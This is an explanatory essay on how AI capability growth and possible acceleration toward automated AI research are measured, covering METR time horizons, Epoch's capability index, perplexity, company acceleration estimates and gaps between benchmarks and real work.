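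The scale has no upper limit, but any set of tasks used to measure AI on it has a longest task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the larger set, the top of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading AI, fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Newer AI soon outgrew this set too, and *i underestimated ai capabilities again* gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for one system. That is more than three and a half doublings, so a single estimate of this kind can't show whether horizons have started growing faster in the past few months.

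The *Epoch Capabilities Index* has no top either, and it doesn't use human time. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The method, item response theory, was developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. In its simplest form, it assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the AI's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. As hugobowne's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explain, not every AI has to take every test. If two systems have no benchmark in common, other systems can link them.

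The formula depends only on the difference between C and D. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so the index has an arbitrary zero, like Celsius. Percentage growth in the index is therefore meaningless, but gains in points can be compared from year to year.

The index still relies on benchmarks that have a maximum score. If the slope a is 0.1, an AI whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one 10 points better scores 73%. An AI 30 points above the difficulty scores 95%, and another 10 points raise that only to 98%. Epoch must keep adding harder benchmarks, or large gains in ability will produce only small differences in score that are easy to confuse with noise.

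Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI ability has no scale on which every extra point means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, one can't say that AI is improving faster. A higher score usually means a better AI, but a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or vice versa. For example, going from never making scientific breakthroughs to occasionally making them would matter far more than any later gain in reliability.

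Lewis is right that a statistical model can't prove its units are equal in this sense. The formula makes points equal only in their effect on the odds of passing tests. The statement "this index is rising twice as fast" can still be true even if nobody agrees on how to measure ability in general.

The choice of measure can change the result. OpenAI has published its systems' *perplexity*, which measures how well they predict text after the first stage of training, before OpenAI trains them to reason and carry out tasks. Lower perplexity is better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. Perplexity has improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3.

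Agreement between different measures is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to AI trained to reason step by step.

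### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest estimate that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year. At the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, they would grow 3.3-fold. Doublings are therefore coming 1.9 times as often, which we can calculate without specifying a final horizon.

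The trend has also supported useful short-range forecasts. Early in 2026, a METR researcher calculated that the older trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 because progress might have sped up. By November, the best public AI had reached 27 hours. A researcher can make such a forecast from a date and the current pace, without an account of where horizons eventually lead.

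METR's other main estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers only Anthropic. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the central finding that the company's version of Epoch's index has been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so we can't tell from this measurement whether Anthropic is making two years of progress in one. Crossing Anthropic's line also requires AI to have caused enough of the speed-up, which is harder to measure.

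Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased AI systems, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks that someone with access only to the public systems could still have argued that ability jumped once and then improved at the old pace.

METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. The answers took little thought, and a faster engineer doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks with clear instructions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding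 up the company's research but says it's hard to tell exactly how much.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its newest system's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in its organisation. However, in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

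Both companies' measurements could be right. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that copies known methods can improve faster for a while even if the best AI keeps improving at the same rate. A measure of takeoff should therefore track the best AI from any company, as Epoch's index does, as well as each company's own progress.

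Training computation would be a simpler measure, but it misses much of the progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude systems Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An endpoint set at some larger number of operations could therefore remain unreached long after AI had passed the level of ability it was meant to represent.

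Another of Anthropic's measures, the share of its research and development work that its AI leads, cannot exceed 100%. The company estimates that this share is 26% and that its AI takes some part in more than 90% of the work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Benjamin Todd has extrapolated the first figure to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Once the share reached 100%, just when the feedback between AI and AI research might become strongest, tracking the rest of takeoff would require a different measure.

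### Whether benchmarks reflect real work

Naam mainly objects that these measures describe tests, while takeoff depends on what AI can do in a research laboratory. AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for faulty tasks and tools. Estimates based on Epoch's index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

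Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the same problem may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten still leaves gaps of about fourfold and threefold.

A constant gap between benchmark results and ability on real work would delay a milestone without changing the pace of progress. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more, because it would mean that ability on real work is growing more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

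OpenAI's data show its agents' estimated success rate rising between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long. So at these low success rates, the length of task that agents could manage more than doubled in seven months, provided researchers gave them similar kinds of work throughout. Naam's slower growth is at 80% success, which is closer to what a company needs before it can stop checking the results. The two sets of figures differ because OpenAI's track what AI can sometimes do and Naam's track what it can do reliably, but both measure pace without a defined endpoint.

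Some research work doesn't yet register on any of these scales. METR asked AI to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When no designs are useful, AI could be improving rapidly at the task or not improving at all. One useful design would show that it had improved. METR would need scores from at least three dates to compare one gain with the next and tell whether progress was accelerating.
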